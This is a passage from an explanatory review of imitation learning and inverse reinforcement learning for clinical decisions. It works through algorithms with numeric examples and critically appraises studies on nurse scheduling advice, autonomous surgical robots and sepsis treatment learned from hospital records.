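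The rule excludes the zero reward, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can apply it efficiently. But the rule is only a convention, because a physician who thinks two doses are almost equally good is as plausible as one with a strong preference.

### Matching what the expert achieves

To get around this ambiguity, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two features, whether the patient's blood pressure is at target and whether the patient has fluid overload. The reward for an interval is then w₁ × target + w₂ × overload. The weights are unknown, but their absolute values sum to at most 1.

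For each feature, the program calculates a discounted total, called a feature expectation:

μ(π) = expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

Here φ(s₀) is the list of feature values in the first interval, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later intervals count less. With γ = 0.9, a patient who is at target only in the first and third intervals has a total of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. A patient who stayed at target indefinitely would have a total of 10. Multiplying by 1 − γ puts the totals on a scale from 0 to 1, which the rest of this example uses.

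Because the reward is a weighted sum, a policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π), the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward under any weights. If they differ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference in reward:

|w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖

The length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, is at most 1, so the difference in reward can't exceed the distance between the two sets of feature expectations. The team can make that distance small without learning the anaesthetist's weights.

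Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm turns expert demonstrations into a policy by repeatedly estimating a reward and finding the best policy for it. Suppose the expert's feature expectations are 0.8 for time at target and 0.3 for overload, and an arbitrary first policy has 0.2 and 0.7. Subtracting the policy's values from the expert's gives the first reward weights, (0.6, −0.4), which reward time at target and penalise overload. The gap between the expert and the policy is √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72.

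A reinforcement learning program now looks for the best policy under these weights. Suppose the policy it finds reaches (0.9, 0.4). Its reward is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.38, slightly more than the expert's 0.36. The algorithm then draws a line from the first policy to the second and finds the point on it that is closest to the expert. The position of this point along the line is

(0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.54 / 0.58 = 0.93

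| | Time at target | Fluid overload | Distance from expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Second policy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The projection cuts the gap from 0.72 to 0.13. If the anaesthetist's true weights were 0.5 and −0.5, for example, her reward would be 0.25 and the mixture's 0.22. The next guess at the weights is again the difference between the expert and the closest point, about (−0.05, −0.12). The weight on time at target is negative because the mixture has more time at target than the anaesthetist does and the algorithm corrects the excess, not because she dislikes good blood pressure. The algorithm repeats these steps until the gap is below a chosen limit.

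The mixture is awkward in a hospital because a program would have to choose a policy at random at the start of each operation and follow it throughout, treating 93% of patients with the second policy and 7% with the arbitrary first one. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person could instead inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one. Here the second policy alone is 0.14 from the expert, so leaving out the first barely worsens the match.

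Abbeel and Ng also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With two features, about 1,750 would guarantee a final gap of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Far fewer can work in practice. In a driving simulation, one of the researchers demonstrated each of five styles for two minutes. One style, "nasty," aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The demonstration had a collision score of 0.117, and the learned policy scored 0.133. The algorithm reproduces whatever the expert appears to pursue, so it would learn to treat patients carelessly if the records showed careless treatment.

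The guarantee covers only the listed features. If the anaesthetist also avoids high vasopressor doses but the features omit this, the learned policy can fall short by an amount that depends on how much avoiding those doses matters to her. Each round also requires finding the best policy for a new reward, so the program must know or be able to simulate how patients respond to each dose.

### Maximum-entropy methods

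Different mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations, so matching them may still leave several ways of treating patients. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as undecided as the demonstrations allow. When each action has a certain outcome, this leads to a simple formula for the probability of an entire course of treatment:

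P(course) = e^(reward of course) / sum of e^(reward) over all possible courses

If only two courses are possible, with rewards of 2 and 1, the formula gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. The method therefore allows for imperfect decisions and assigns higher probability to small mistakes than to large ones. A reward of zero everywhere would make all courses equally likely, so it no longer explains an expert who consistently chooses one. Some ambiguity remains, because adding the same number to every course's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

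The program learns the weights by comparing the expert's feature totals with those the formula predicts. If the anaesthetist keeps patients at target 80% of the time and the current weights predict 60%, the program raises the weight for time at target. It stops when the totals match. Predicting the totals requires a model of how patients respond.

Ramachandran and Amir instead handle the ambiguity with a Bayesian method, which combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to calculate a probability for each possible reward. If protecting the kidneys and following the protocol fit the records equally well, both remain possible, and the team can look for patients for whom the two would lead to different doses.

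### Learning from records alone

A team could estimate a model of patients' responses from the records and run one of these algorithms on it. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, advise against this unless there are few possible states. The other usual workaround, estimating from old records how each new policy would have performed, is unreliable and would have to be repeated in every round. Their method, energy-based distribution matching (EDM), needs neither a simulator nor further answers from the expert. It extends behaviour cloning so that the model also learns which states are typical of the expert's patients.

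EDM uses a quantity that behaviour cloning ignores. For each state, the network produces a score for every action and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores for two actions are 2 and 1 in state A, and 1 and 0 in state B. The probabilities are 73% and 27% in both states, because only the difference between the scores matters. EDM uses the overall level of the scores to represent how common the state is:

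energy of state s = −ln(sum of e^(score) over all actions)

A lower energy means a more common state. The sum is e² + e¹ = 10.1 for A and e¹ + e⁰ = 3.7 for B, so under the model A is 2.7 times as common as B.

Training combines two losses. The first is the log loss on the recorded actions, as in behaviour cloning. The second is the average energy of the recorded states minus the average energy of artificial states drawn from the model. The program draws each artificial state by starting with a random or previously drawn state and repeatedly moving it towards lower energy, with some random noise. The second loss makes the recorded states more probable and the artificial ones less probable until the two sets look alike. Because both losses adjust the same network, what the network learns about the patients can also improve its choice of actions.

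Jarrett and colleagues tested EDM on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, by having it predict whether physicians gave antibiotics, ventilator support, both or neither on each day. It matched 72.0% of the decisions, compared with 69.6% for behaviour cloning and 68.2% for an inverse reinforcement learning method adapted to work from records. EDM's advantage on simulated control tasks was largest when there were few demonstrations.

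EDM's gain over behaviour cloning on the hospital data is about 24 decisions in 1,000. EDM can't remove the cause of compounding errors, because its artificial states come from a model of the expert's patients and not from following the learned policy. The researchers acknowledge that such states "can only be so useful". If the policy puts a patient in a state that never occurred under the anaesthetist, EDM has no data on what to do next.

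*Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) argues that the way episodes end can bias methods that match how often states occur. Its method instead uses the recorded transitions from one state to the next, and it did as well as or better than earlier methods on simulated control tasks.

However, results from simulated tasks may be too optimistic for a hospital. In *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning*, Smith, Maystre and colleagues (2023) point out that the vast majority of earlier studies of offline reinforcement learning tuned their settings by trying out policies in the test environment, which in a hospital would mean trying them on patients. Smith and colleagues therefore chose their settings using only the recorded data.

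### Whether imitation limits performance

A policy that matches the expert also inherits her weaknesses. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that, under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the learned policy performs neither much worse nor much better than the expert.

A model that copies physicians can still slightly outperform an individual physician. If an anaesthetist occasionally sets a wrong dose by accident, a model that always picks the most common dose for a given patient state leaves out those errors, much as a vote among radiologists removes individual mistakes. However, copying can't remove an error that most physicians make.

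To improve on the expert, the program needs information about what counts as better. In Syed and Schapire's method, the team states which features are good and which are bad, but not how much each one matters. Suppose a policy reaches 0.85 for time at target and 0.20 for fluid overload, compared with the expert's 0.80 and 0.30. It is better on both features, so it earns a higher reward whatever their weights are. The projection algorithm would instead treat the policy as 0.11 away from the expert and move it back towards her.

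Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game between the program and an imaginary opponent who chooses the weights. In each round, the opponent puts more weight on the features where the latest policy does worst relative to the expert, and the program finds the best policy for the new weights. The mixture of the policies from all the rounds is guaranteed to do at least about as well as the expert. With k features, the number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the projection algorithm.

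The method was demonstrated on a small driving game. In a hospital, it would depend heavily on a complete and correct list of features. A policy might reach 0.85 and 0.20 on the two features by giving vasopressor doses high enough to cut off blood flow to the bowel, and neither feature would measure the harm.

A policy can also be learned from ranked demonstrations. Suppose a panel compares three operations that have the same time at target but overload scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and ranks those with less overload higher. A policy that copied the average of the three would aim for a score of 0.4. A program that infers a reward from the ranking learns that less overload is better and may look for a policy that reaches 0.2. That policy improves on the best demonstration only if less overload is still better below 0.3, and at some point the patient has too little fluid. Comparisons can also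 come from single decisions, as in pairwise apprenticeship scheduling, which compares the task an expert chose with those she passed over.

Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, found that adding weaker demonstrations made the learned policies worse if the demonstrations were unranked and better if they were ranked. The dissertation describes two extensions of EDM for clinical and student records. THEMES allows goals to change over time, and CCHAL also weights individual decisions by their results.

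Islam also tested a policy trained with EDM in a classroom, where it overrode a student's choice of how to work on a problem only when its own choice differed. Students guided by this policy learned significantly more than a group that received the same expert-designed types of exercise without adaptive guidance. After adjustment for starting level, they also did better on the final test than students guided by a reinforcement learning policy trained on far more data. Neither comparison included the demonstrators themselves.

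On the hospital records, Jarrett and colleagues measured only agreement with the physicians, so any decision that would have been better for the patient than the physician's counted as an error.

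## Learning nurse scheduling and surgery from purpose-made demonstrations

Hospital records show what clinicians did, but often not what they knew when they decided. For example, a labour ward's records may not show exactly when a nurse made a decision or how full the ward was at the time. Molina, Gombolay and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Labor and Delivery Unit Census and Delays in Patient Management*, avoided this problem by using a computer simulation of the ward at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. When an experienced nurse plays a simulated shift, the program can store each decision together with what was on her screen, so a model can learn from the same information she used. Surgeons can make similar demonstrations by operating with instruments that record their movements.

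### The resource nurse's problem

A resource nurse runs the labour ward during a shift. She assigns each patient a room and a nurse, and she may also delay a planned caesarean or call in more staff. A nurse can usually care for two patients at once, but only one if that patient is pushing or in the operating room. Nobody knows in advance when patients will arrive or how long each stage of labour will take.

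*Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that advises the resource nurse. The system can't calculate the best plan because there are too many to search. With 10 nurses, 20 patients and 72 ten-minute steps in a 12-hour shift, there are 14,400 yes-or-no choices about who looks after whom, which gives 2^14,400 combinations. The researchers also counted rooms and planned minute by minute, and estimated more than 2^1,000,000 combinations in the worst case.

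The team also didn't know what a program should optimise. Short waits, an even workload and a free operating room for emergencies can conflict, and experts find it easier to list what they consider than to explain how they weigh it. Inverse reinforcement learning could try to infer the weights, but Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has to find the best policy again after every new guess at them, which is impractical for a problem this large. So they trained a model to predict the nurses' choices directly, as in behaviour cloning.

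### From choices to comparisons

*Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full. Each possible assignment combines a patient, a nurse and a room. Its features include the number of patients the nurse already has and whether the room is occupied. When the resource nurse picks an assignment, the program pairs it with each one she passed over and subtracts one set of features from the other.

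Suppose a new patient needs a bed and there are three options. Option A is a nurse with no patients and a free room, B is a nurse with one patient and a free room, and C is a nurse with no patients and an occupied room. Written as (nurse's patients, room occupied), these are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The resource nurse chooses A, which gives the program four training examples:

- A − B = (−1, 0), with the label 1, meaning that she preferred the first option of the pair
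- B − A = (1, 0), with the label 0
- A − C = (0, −1), with the label 1
- C − A = (0, 1), with the label 0

The program doesn't compare B with C, because her choice doesn't show which of them she would have preferred.

A decision tree, which is a series of simple questions about the features, then learns to predict the label. Suppose that after many decisions the tree has learned to prefer the free room and, if both rooms are free, the nurse with fewer patients. For the next patient, the program compares every option with every other and counts the wins:

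| Option | Nurse's patients | Room | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | Free | 1 |
| E | 1 | Free | 2 |
| F | 0 | Occupied | 0 |

It recommends E. The same tree works for three options or 300 because it compares only two at a time. However, anything that is the same for all options, such as the number of idle nurses, cancels out in the subtraction, so the program has to add it to each example separately. In the general method, a second classifier decides whether to make the best assignment now or wait.

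Seven resource nurses supplied the training data by playing the simulation for a total of two and a half hours. In that time, they made about 3,000 decisions across 60 hours of simulated ward time.

The researchers also tested how many demonstrations the method needs, using artificial problems in which a program acted as the expert and scheduled 20 tasks for two workers. When the model learned from 15 schedules, its sensitivity and specificity averaged at least 90%, even when the program picked a random task 20% of the time. But the program otherwise followed fixed rules, whereas two resource nurses may have different and equally sensible habits.

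### Good advice and deliberately bad advice

The 2016 experiment had 17 participants, all physicians or nurses. The journal version, *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018), increased the number to 24, and the results below are for this larger group. None of the seven nurses who supplied the training data took part.

Each participant played the resource nurse in four ten-minute games and accepted or rejected the system's recommendations. The advice came from Nao, a small humanoid robot, in two games and from the computer alone in the other two, with the same synthetic voice and on-screen text. Each participant received good advice in two games and bad advice in two, without being told which.

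To give bad advice, the program recommended the option that won the fewest comparisons. In the example above, this is F, the occupied room, which any nurse would reject. The program therefore sometimes considered only feasible options, and in this example it would then have recommended D, the busiest nurse.

| Source of advice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) |
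| Computer alone | 176 of 203 (86.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |

The differences between the robot and the computer were not statistically significant. This was reassuring, because people in earlier studies had followed robots even when the robots were obviously malfunctioning.

Participants using the computer seemed to make more errors when the quality of its advice changed. Those who had just played two games with good advice accepted 17.6% of the computer's bad advice in the next game, compared with 6.7% for those already in their second game with bad advice. With the robot, the difference was smaller and not significant. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that a physical robot may help people adjust to such changes.

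The evidence for this is thin. The two percentages for the computer come from nine acceptances out of 51 and four out of 60. The reported p value of 0.036 is one-sided, and the two-sided test the researchers used for their main comparison would give about 0.07. Participants who got bad advice from the robot in their first game also accepted 17.6% of it, so people may just need time to recognise bad advice from either source.

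### What acceptance leaves unproved

A high acceptance rate shows that the model learned to tell assignments that nurses find reasonable from ones they don't, but Gombolay and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove the advice is good. Testing whether the ward runs better with the advice requires measuring outcomes such as waiting times, delays before caesareans and the nurses' workload.

The team could answer that question for another task, a naval game in which players use decoys to divert missiles, because the game had an agreed score and the labour ward simulation did not. A policy trained on successful games by human players averaged 87,540 points, compared with 74,728 for the players, and beat their average in 12 of 16 scenarios.

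Nurses may also accept advice that reproduces their own weaknesses. In the same simulation, Molina and colleagues found that each additional patient in the waiting room was associated with 14 more minutes of delay in getting a patient who needed a caesarean to the operating room. Some delay is unavoidable when a ward is full, but a model trained on these decisions would learn the avoidable delays too, and a nurse with the same habits might see nothing wrong with its advice.

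The simulation only approximated the ward. Of 13 resource nurses who played it, 11 said it reflected their experience "somewhat well" and two said "very well". In a test with 15 nurses, who accepted 88.4% of the good advice and rejected 88.2% of the bad, some rejected recommendations for patients with heart problems because only one room on the real ward had cardiac monitors. The nurses knew this from their work, but the simulation left it out and the model had no feature for it. Purpose-made demonstrations therefore capture only the information that the designers thought to include. Gombolay and colleagues propose active learning to find such gaps, which here would mean asking nurses about missing features as well as individual cases.

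### Three hours on the real ward

The team then tried the robot on the labour ward. The simulation had supplied the state of the ward as data, but here the robot had to use a camera to read it from a whiteboard. In an earlier test with 15 handwritten names, the software read about 84% correctly. At that rate, it would misread about three names on a board of 20, so a person confirmed its readings. Staff asked their questions aloud, using set phrases such as "Where should I move the patient in room 1A?"

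Over three hours, a physician, a resource nurse and a labour nurse asked the robot ten questions. Seven exchanges succeeded, and three failed because of background noise. This shows the equipment could work on a busy ward, but ten questions are far too few to show any effect on patients. The resource nurse thought the robot could help new colleagues practise the role, and the labour nurse also saw it as a teaching tool.

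### Removing gallbladders

A surgical robot has to learn continuous movements instead of choices from a list. Surgeons control every movement of the robots now used in operating rooms, as Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) explains. These robots record how their instruments move while a surgeon steers them, so an operation can also serve as a demonstration.

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to perform part of a gallbladder removal. According to The Robot Report, it learned from videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers, with captions describing the tasks. The procedure had 17 tasks and took several minutes. The robot had to find and grip certain ducts and arteries, place clips on them and cut them with scissors.

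SRT-H has two policies. The high-level policy assesses the situation and gives an instruction in words, which the low-level policy turns into movements. If the gripper misses the gallbladder, the high-level policy can give a correction instead of going on to the next task. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, a person can also correct the robot by voice, for example by saying "move the left arm a bit to the left", and the robot learns from this feedback.

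The corrections address the compounding errors of behaviour cloning, such as those that follow a poor grip. A short spoken correction is much easier for the surgeon to give than the exact movement of two robot arms, which she would have to provide for each such state with DAgger.

The robot completed the procedure without human intervention on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen in training. It also coped with a blood-like dye that hid the surrounding tissue, according to Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*. But eight is a small sample, and a robot with a true success rate of only 69% would succeed eight times in a row about once in 20 such tests. The researchers had also removed the organs from the pigs, so the tissue didn't bleed or move with the animal's breathing.

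### Appendectomies in live rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), a team in Seoul, have since tested a learned policy on live animals. Surgeons still do most keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments, whose movements nobody records, so the team attached small sensors to ordinary instruments to measure their angle, depth in the body and jaw opening. Surgery on four live rabbits produced 849 usable demonstrations of removing the appendix, totalling 135 minutes.

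An average demonstration lasted less than ten seconds and covered gripping the appendix, lifting it, approaching it with the second instrument and cutting it with an electric current. Because an appendix can be cut off only once, the surgeon rehearsed most of the cuts with the current off. At most four of the 849 demonstrations included a real cut.

The sensor readings also had to be synchronized. In an early version, the depth reading lagged about a third of a second behind the angle, more than three steps for a policy that plans ten movements a second. The team trained policies with and without a correction for this lag and compared them in a simulation of the operation. The uncorrected version predicted the surgeon's recorded movements slightly better, with an average error of 0.138 compared with 0.148. But it lifted the appendix safely in only 19% of simulated attempts, compared with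 81% for the corrected version.

The same problem appeared when the team varied how much of a pretrained image network to retrain. As they retrained more of it, prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated attempts in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each figure comes from only 16 attempts, but the difference is large. A hospital that chose the policy closest to the surgeon's recorded movements would have chosen one of the most dangerous policies. Yee and colleagues instead compared 31 designs by how often they completed the approach safely in simulation, then retrained the best one on the live demonstrations.

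They then tested it once on each of four other rabbits. A surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, pressed a key to tell the policy which phase of the operation came next, and could take over at any time. In three rabbits, the policy went from the first grip to the final cut in 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, one robot arm started in an awkward position, and a safety program stopped it before the policy could move it. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

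The system relied on the surgeon's keypresses to identify the phase. The team had also trained a program to recognise the phase from video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the four phases. The researchers also report that the cutting instrument's jaws were closed whenever the current was on. This is weak evidence that the policy had learned to cut safely, because the controller blocked the current unless the jaws were closed.

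The study also suggests caution about results on dead tissue. Training first on 533 demonstrations with rabbit cadavers made almost no difference once all the live demonstrations were available. But the sensors and one instrument had changed between the cadaver and live demonstrations, so the tissue may not be the only reason.

Existing surgical videos would provide far more demonstrations than any team could record. *SurgVIL* (2026) uses such videos by estimating the instruments' movements from the images. According to Yee and colleagues, such estimates are off by 6 to 12 mm, and in their simulation a depth error of 2.7 mm was enough to prevent most lifts.

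### Corrections and failures

On the labour ward, a nurse who disagreed with a recommendation rejected it and made her own assignment. This protected the patient, but the model did not learn why its advice was wrong. To account for the cardiac monitors, the team would have to add a feature and retrain the model. With SRT-H, a correction can change the movement already under way. The surgeon in the rabbit study could take over, but could not give the policy instructions for improving its grip.

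Suppose the ward system recommends a room without a cardiac monitor for a patient with heart disease. The resource nurse has time to object and can still move the patient an hour later. But if she accepts the advice, nobody may notice the mistake until the patient's heart rhythm becomes dangerous.

A surgical robot can cut the wrong duct within seconds. An expert who takes over immediately afterwards can correct most bad room assignments but cannot undo a cut. The policy in the rabbit study ran five times a second, too fast for a surgeon to approve each of the robot's movements the way a nurse approves each room assignment.

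One solution is to give the robot a smaller job, as in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), where it handles the thread while a surgeon sews. Another is to build limits into the controller, like the one that stopped the arm in the fourth rabbit. The controller can then detect a joint bent too far or an instrument pushing too hard, but the robot can still clip the wrong duct without exceeding any of these limits.

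## Learning treatment decisions from hospital records

Few hospitals can ask clinicians to record demonstrations for a model, but all hospitals keep records of past patients. Much of the research on learning from these records concerns sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Up to half of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die. Clinicians treat sepsis with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but nobody knows the best combination for each patient.

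In the labour-ward simulation, the program stored everything the nurse saw on her screen. At a real bedside, a physician may notice mottled skin, or hear from a relative that the patient was confused the night before, without writing either down.

### How a missing fact reverses a result

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded blood pressure, heart rate and blood test results. Half of them look gravely ill, but the record doesn't show this. Physicians give a vasopressor early to most of those who look gravely ill and to few of the others.

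| Patients | Deaths with early vasopressor | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Look gravely ill | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Look less ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All | 165 of 500 (33%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet overall the treated patients died almost twice as often as untreated patients. The patient's appearance is a confounder, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the record included it, a program could compare patients who looked equally ill.

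The harm depends on the program's objective. If it is designed to choose the treatment with the best survival, it will stop giving the drug, and deaths among 1,000 such patients will rise from 255 to 300. If it is designed to copy the physicians, it will give the drug to half the patients without information about which ones look gravely ill, and about 263 will die. Copying does less harm here because it preserves the physicians' overall rate of treatment.

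Physicians also differ in skill and aims. Pace and colleagues point to wide, unwarranted variation in practice between regions and institutions. If one physician gives fluids generously and another sparingly, a model trained on both physicians' decisions may recommend a middle course that neither would choose. Each physician's aims also change, from stopping an infection to keeping blood flowing to the organs once shock sets in.

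Researchers can't use real records to check whether a method has recovered the physicians' policy, because nobody knows what that policy was. *The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment* (Chan, Bica and colleagues, 2021) therefore provides simulated records. One model, trained on data from hospital wards and intensive care, generates the patients, and a separate one makes the clinicians' decisions. Researchers can choose the decision policy and set how consistent the clinicians are, how much their practice varies and how much confounding there is. They can then check whether their method recovers the policy they chose. The simulation has no rewards, so it can test how well a method explains clinicians' decisions but not whether the policy it learns would help patients.

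### From patient files to demonstrations

Before training, a team has to define the patient's state, the time between decisions and the available actions, and decide whose treatment counts as expert. In *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions*, Yang, Gao and Chi (2023) made these choices for records from Christiana Care, an American health system. They started with 52,919 visits by patients with a suspected infection.

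Clinicians suggested 14 measurements for the state, including blood pressure, temperature and lactate, a blood value that often rises in sepsis. The team added the highest and lowest value of each from the past hour, making 42 numbers in total. On average, about 80% of the measurements were missing at any recorded moment, because blood tests are done less often than monitors record heart rate. The researchers filled each gap with the last known value, or with the average if there was none. The model may therefore receive a lactate value that is many hours old as if it were current.

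Yang and colleagues kept the irregular intervals between recorded moments, which ranged from less than a second to 28 hours. Other teams use fixed steps, such as the 15-minute steps in Adiyeke and colleagues' surgical model. Long steps leave fewer gaps in the data, but a patient's blood pressure can fall and recover within a four-hour step, and the record may not show whether the patient received a drug before or after the pressure fell.

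The only action in the model was whether clinicians had scheduled antibiotics. This is easy to read from the records, but it leaves out fluids and vasopressors. If a patient received all three and recovered, the model can't separate their effects.

To find examples of expert treatment, the researchers trained 100 classifiers to predict septic shock from data recorded before the first intervention. They kept the patients for whom more than 80 of the classifiers agreed. If the classifiers predicted shock but the patient never developed it, the researchers assumed the treatment had worked and counted it as an expert demonstration. Only 195 courses of treatment qualified.

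Some of these patients may have avoided shock without the treatment. If the prediction of shock is wrong for 5% of 2,000 patients, 100 patients enter the expert set by luck. The definition of shock causes another problem. The team counted any use of a vasopressor as shock, as well as persistent low blood pressure. A physician who gave the drug early enough to prevent a long period of low pressure could therefore have her success recorded as a failure.

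### Dividing a patient's course into phases

Yang and colleagues' method, THEMES, allows for changing aims by dividing each course into phases. It repeats three steps:

1. The program compares each pair of successive states with the others and groups moments at which the measurements vary together in a similar way. In one phase, for example, the heart rate may rise whenever blood pressure falls, while in another it may stay high throughout. The program found 11 types of phase.
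2. It sorts the phases by the decisions clinicians made in them and fits a separate policy to each group, using the energy-based method of Jarrett and colleagues (EDM). This produced three policies.
3. It infers a reward for each combination of phase type and policy, then uses these rewards to redraw the boundaries between phases.

A penalty for changing phase prevents the program from dividing a course into tiny pieces. The penalty shrinks as the gap between measurements grows, because a patient's condition can change a lot overnight. The time-dependent part of the formula is 1/ln(e + gap), which equals 1 when there is no gap and 0.39 when the gap is ten time units.

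The second step estimates the probability that each phase belongs to each policy. Suppose a phase contains three decisions, and policy A gives the clinicians' actual choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a product of 0.65. Policy B gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, for a product of 0.10. If both policies were equally likely beforehand, the phase has an 87% probability of belonging to A. The program then refits each policy using these probabilities as weights and sorts the phases again.

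On courses left out of training, THEMES predicted the antibiotic decisions with an AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.817 for EDM with a single policy. A version that allowed different policies for different patients, but only one per patient, scored 0.807, no better than EDM. Most of the gain therefore came from dividing each course into phases. Using the rewards to redraw the boundaries raised the AUC by only 0.001. Each test set contained only about 39 courses, all selected as successful.

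### Using weaker and failed courses

Keeping only 195 courses discards almost everything a hospital has recorded. Islam developed two extensions of THEMES that use more of the data, and tested them on records from Christiana Care, the Mayo Clinic and MIMIC-III.

HALIDE gives each course a weight according to its quality, which in the hospital data comes from a program that predicts shock:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−αz))

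z is the quality of the course, and α sets how sharply the weights differ. With α = 1, a good course with z = 2 has a weight of 0.88 and a poor one with z = −2 has a weight of 0.12. In training, a wrong prediction on a decision from the good course counts about seven times as much as one from the poor course. The table shows the AUC for predicting clinicians' actions.

| Records | Expert courses, unweighted | Expert courses, weighted | All courses, unweighted | All courses, weighted (HALIDE) |
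|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiana Care | 0.725 | 0.742 | 0.679 | 0.700 |
| Mayo Clinic | 0.622 | 0.616 | 0.622 | 0.632 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.858 | 0.874 |

Weighting helped whenever the training data included all courses. At Christiana Care, though, it recovered less than half of the loss from adding the weaker courses, and training on expert courses alone worked better. The gain on MIMIC-III was small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.11).

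HALIDE treats all decisions in a course as equally good, whereas CCHAL tries to find the ones that mattered. It first spreads the quality of each course over its decisions, so that similar actions in similar states get similar credit. Then it looks for states in which clinicians acted differently in successful and failed courses.

Suppose clinicians gave antibiotics in 12 of the 15 most similar states from successful courses and in 3 of the 15 most similar states from failed courses. CCHAL adds one to each count to avoid probabilities of zero, which gives shares of 13/17 and 4/17. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, is then 0.21. If clinicians had given antibiotics in 12 states of each group, the divergence would be 0 and the decision would not influence the policy.

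CCHAL fits its policies only to successful courses, weighting each decision by its credit times this divergence. It uses both successful and failed courses to infer the reward, which should score successful courses higher. This step compares every successful course with every failed one, whereas the search for states where clinicians acted differently compares only patients with a similar risk of shock before treatment.

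The next table compares CCHAL with THEMES. The Jaccard score is the number of times the model and the clinician both chose an action, divided by the number of times at least one of them did.

| Records | AUC, THEMES | AUC, CCHAL | Jaccard, THEMES | Jaccard, CCHAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiana Care | 0.614 | 0.693 | 0.517 | 0.605 |
| Mayo Clinic | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.744 | 0.794 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.883 | 0.890 |

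CCHAL did better on the first two datasets and about equally well on the third. Islam attributes this to all three additions: assigning credit to single decisions, searching for critical states and using failed courses. But when Islam removed any one of them, CCHAL's Jaccard score fell well below that of THEMES, which has none of them. On the Mayo records, CCHAL's score fell from 0.794 to between 0.540 and 0.558. Either the additions work only together, or the versions differed in some other way.

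How the data are prepared seems to matter at least as much as the method. For Christiana Care, the AUC of THEMES is 0.905 in the 2023 paper but 0.725 and 0.614 in the two comparisons above, so scores from different comparisons can't be used to rank the methods. The records used for CCHAL also contained equal numbers of visits with and without shock, whereas only about 7% of the Christiana Care visits that Yang and colleagues classified involved shock.

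Learning from failed courses of treatment brings back confounding. In the vasopressor example, 65% of the patients who died had received the drug, compared with 45% of the survivors. CCHAL could wrongly identify the drug as a cause of failure. Matching patients by initial risk doesn't prevent this error, because the program estimates that risk from the same incomplete record and doesn't match patients when it infers the reward.

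### Agreement is not benefit

All these scores measure agreement with clinicians, so a model could raise its score by predicting their mistakes more accurately. Islam describes one patient at Christiana Care whom the physician first treated 486 minutes after arrival. CCHAL recommended treatment at 65 minutes, when the patient's vital signs were already abnormal. Islam presents the early recommendation as a strength, and it may well be one, but the scores count each such recommendation as an error. Nobody treated the patient at 65 minutes, so the record can't show whether treatment then would have helped.

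The dissertation's live test was the classroom experiment, which involved 104 students and a policy trained with EDM, not THEMES, HALIDE or CCHAL. The policy overrode 28% of the students' choices about how to study, compared with 67% for a reinforcement learning policy. The students' better results are evidence that a learned policy can help people outside a simulation, but they don't show that these methods improve sepsis treatment.

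### Optimising survival

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). The system was designed to improve on physicians' choices of fluids and vasopressors. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, it analysed the records of 96,000 patients in American intensive care units.

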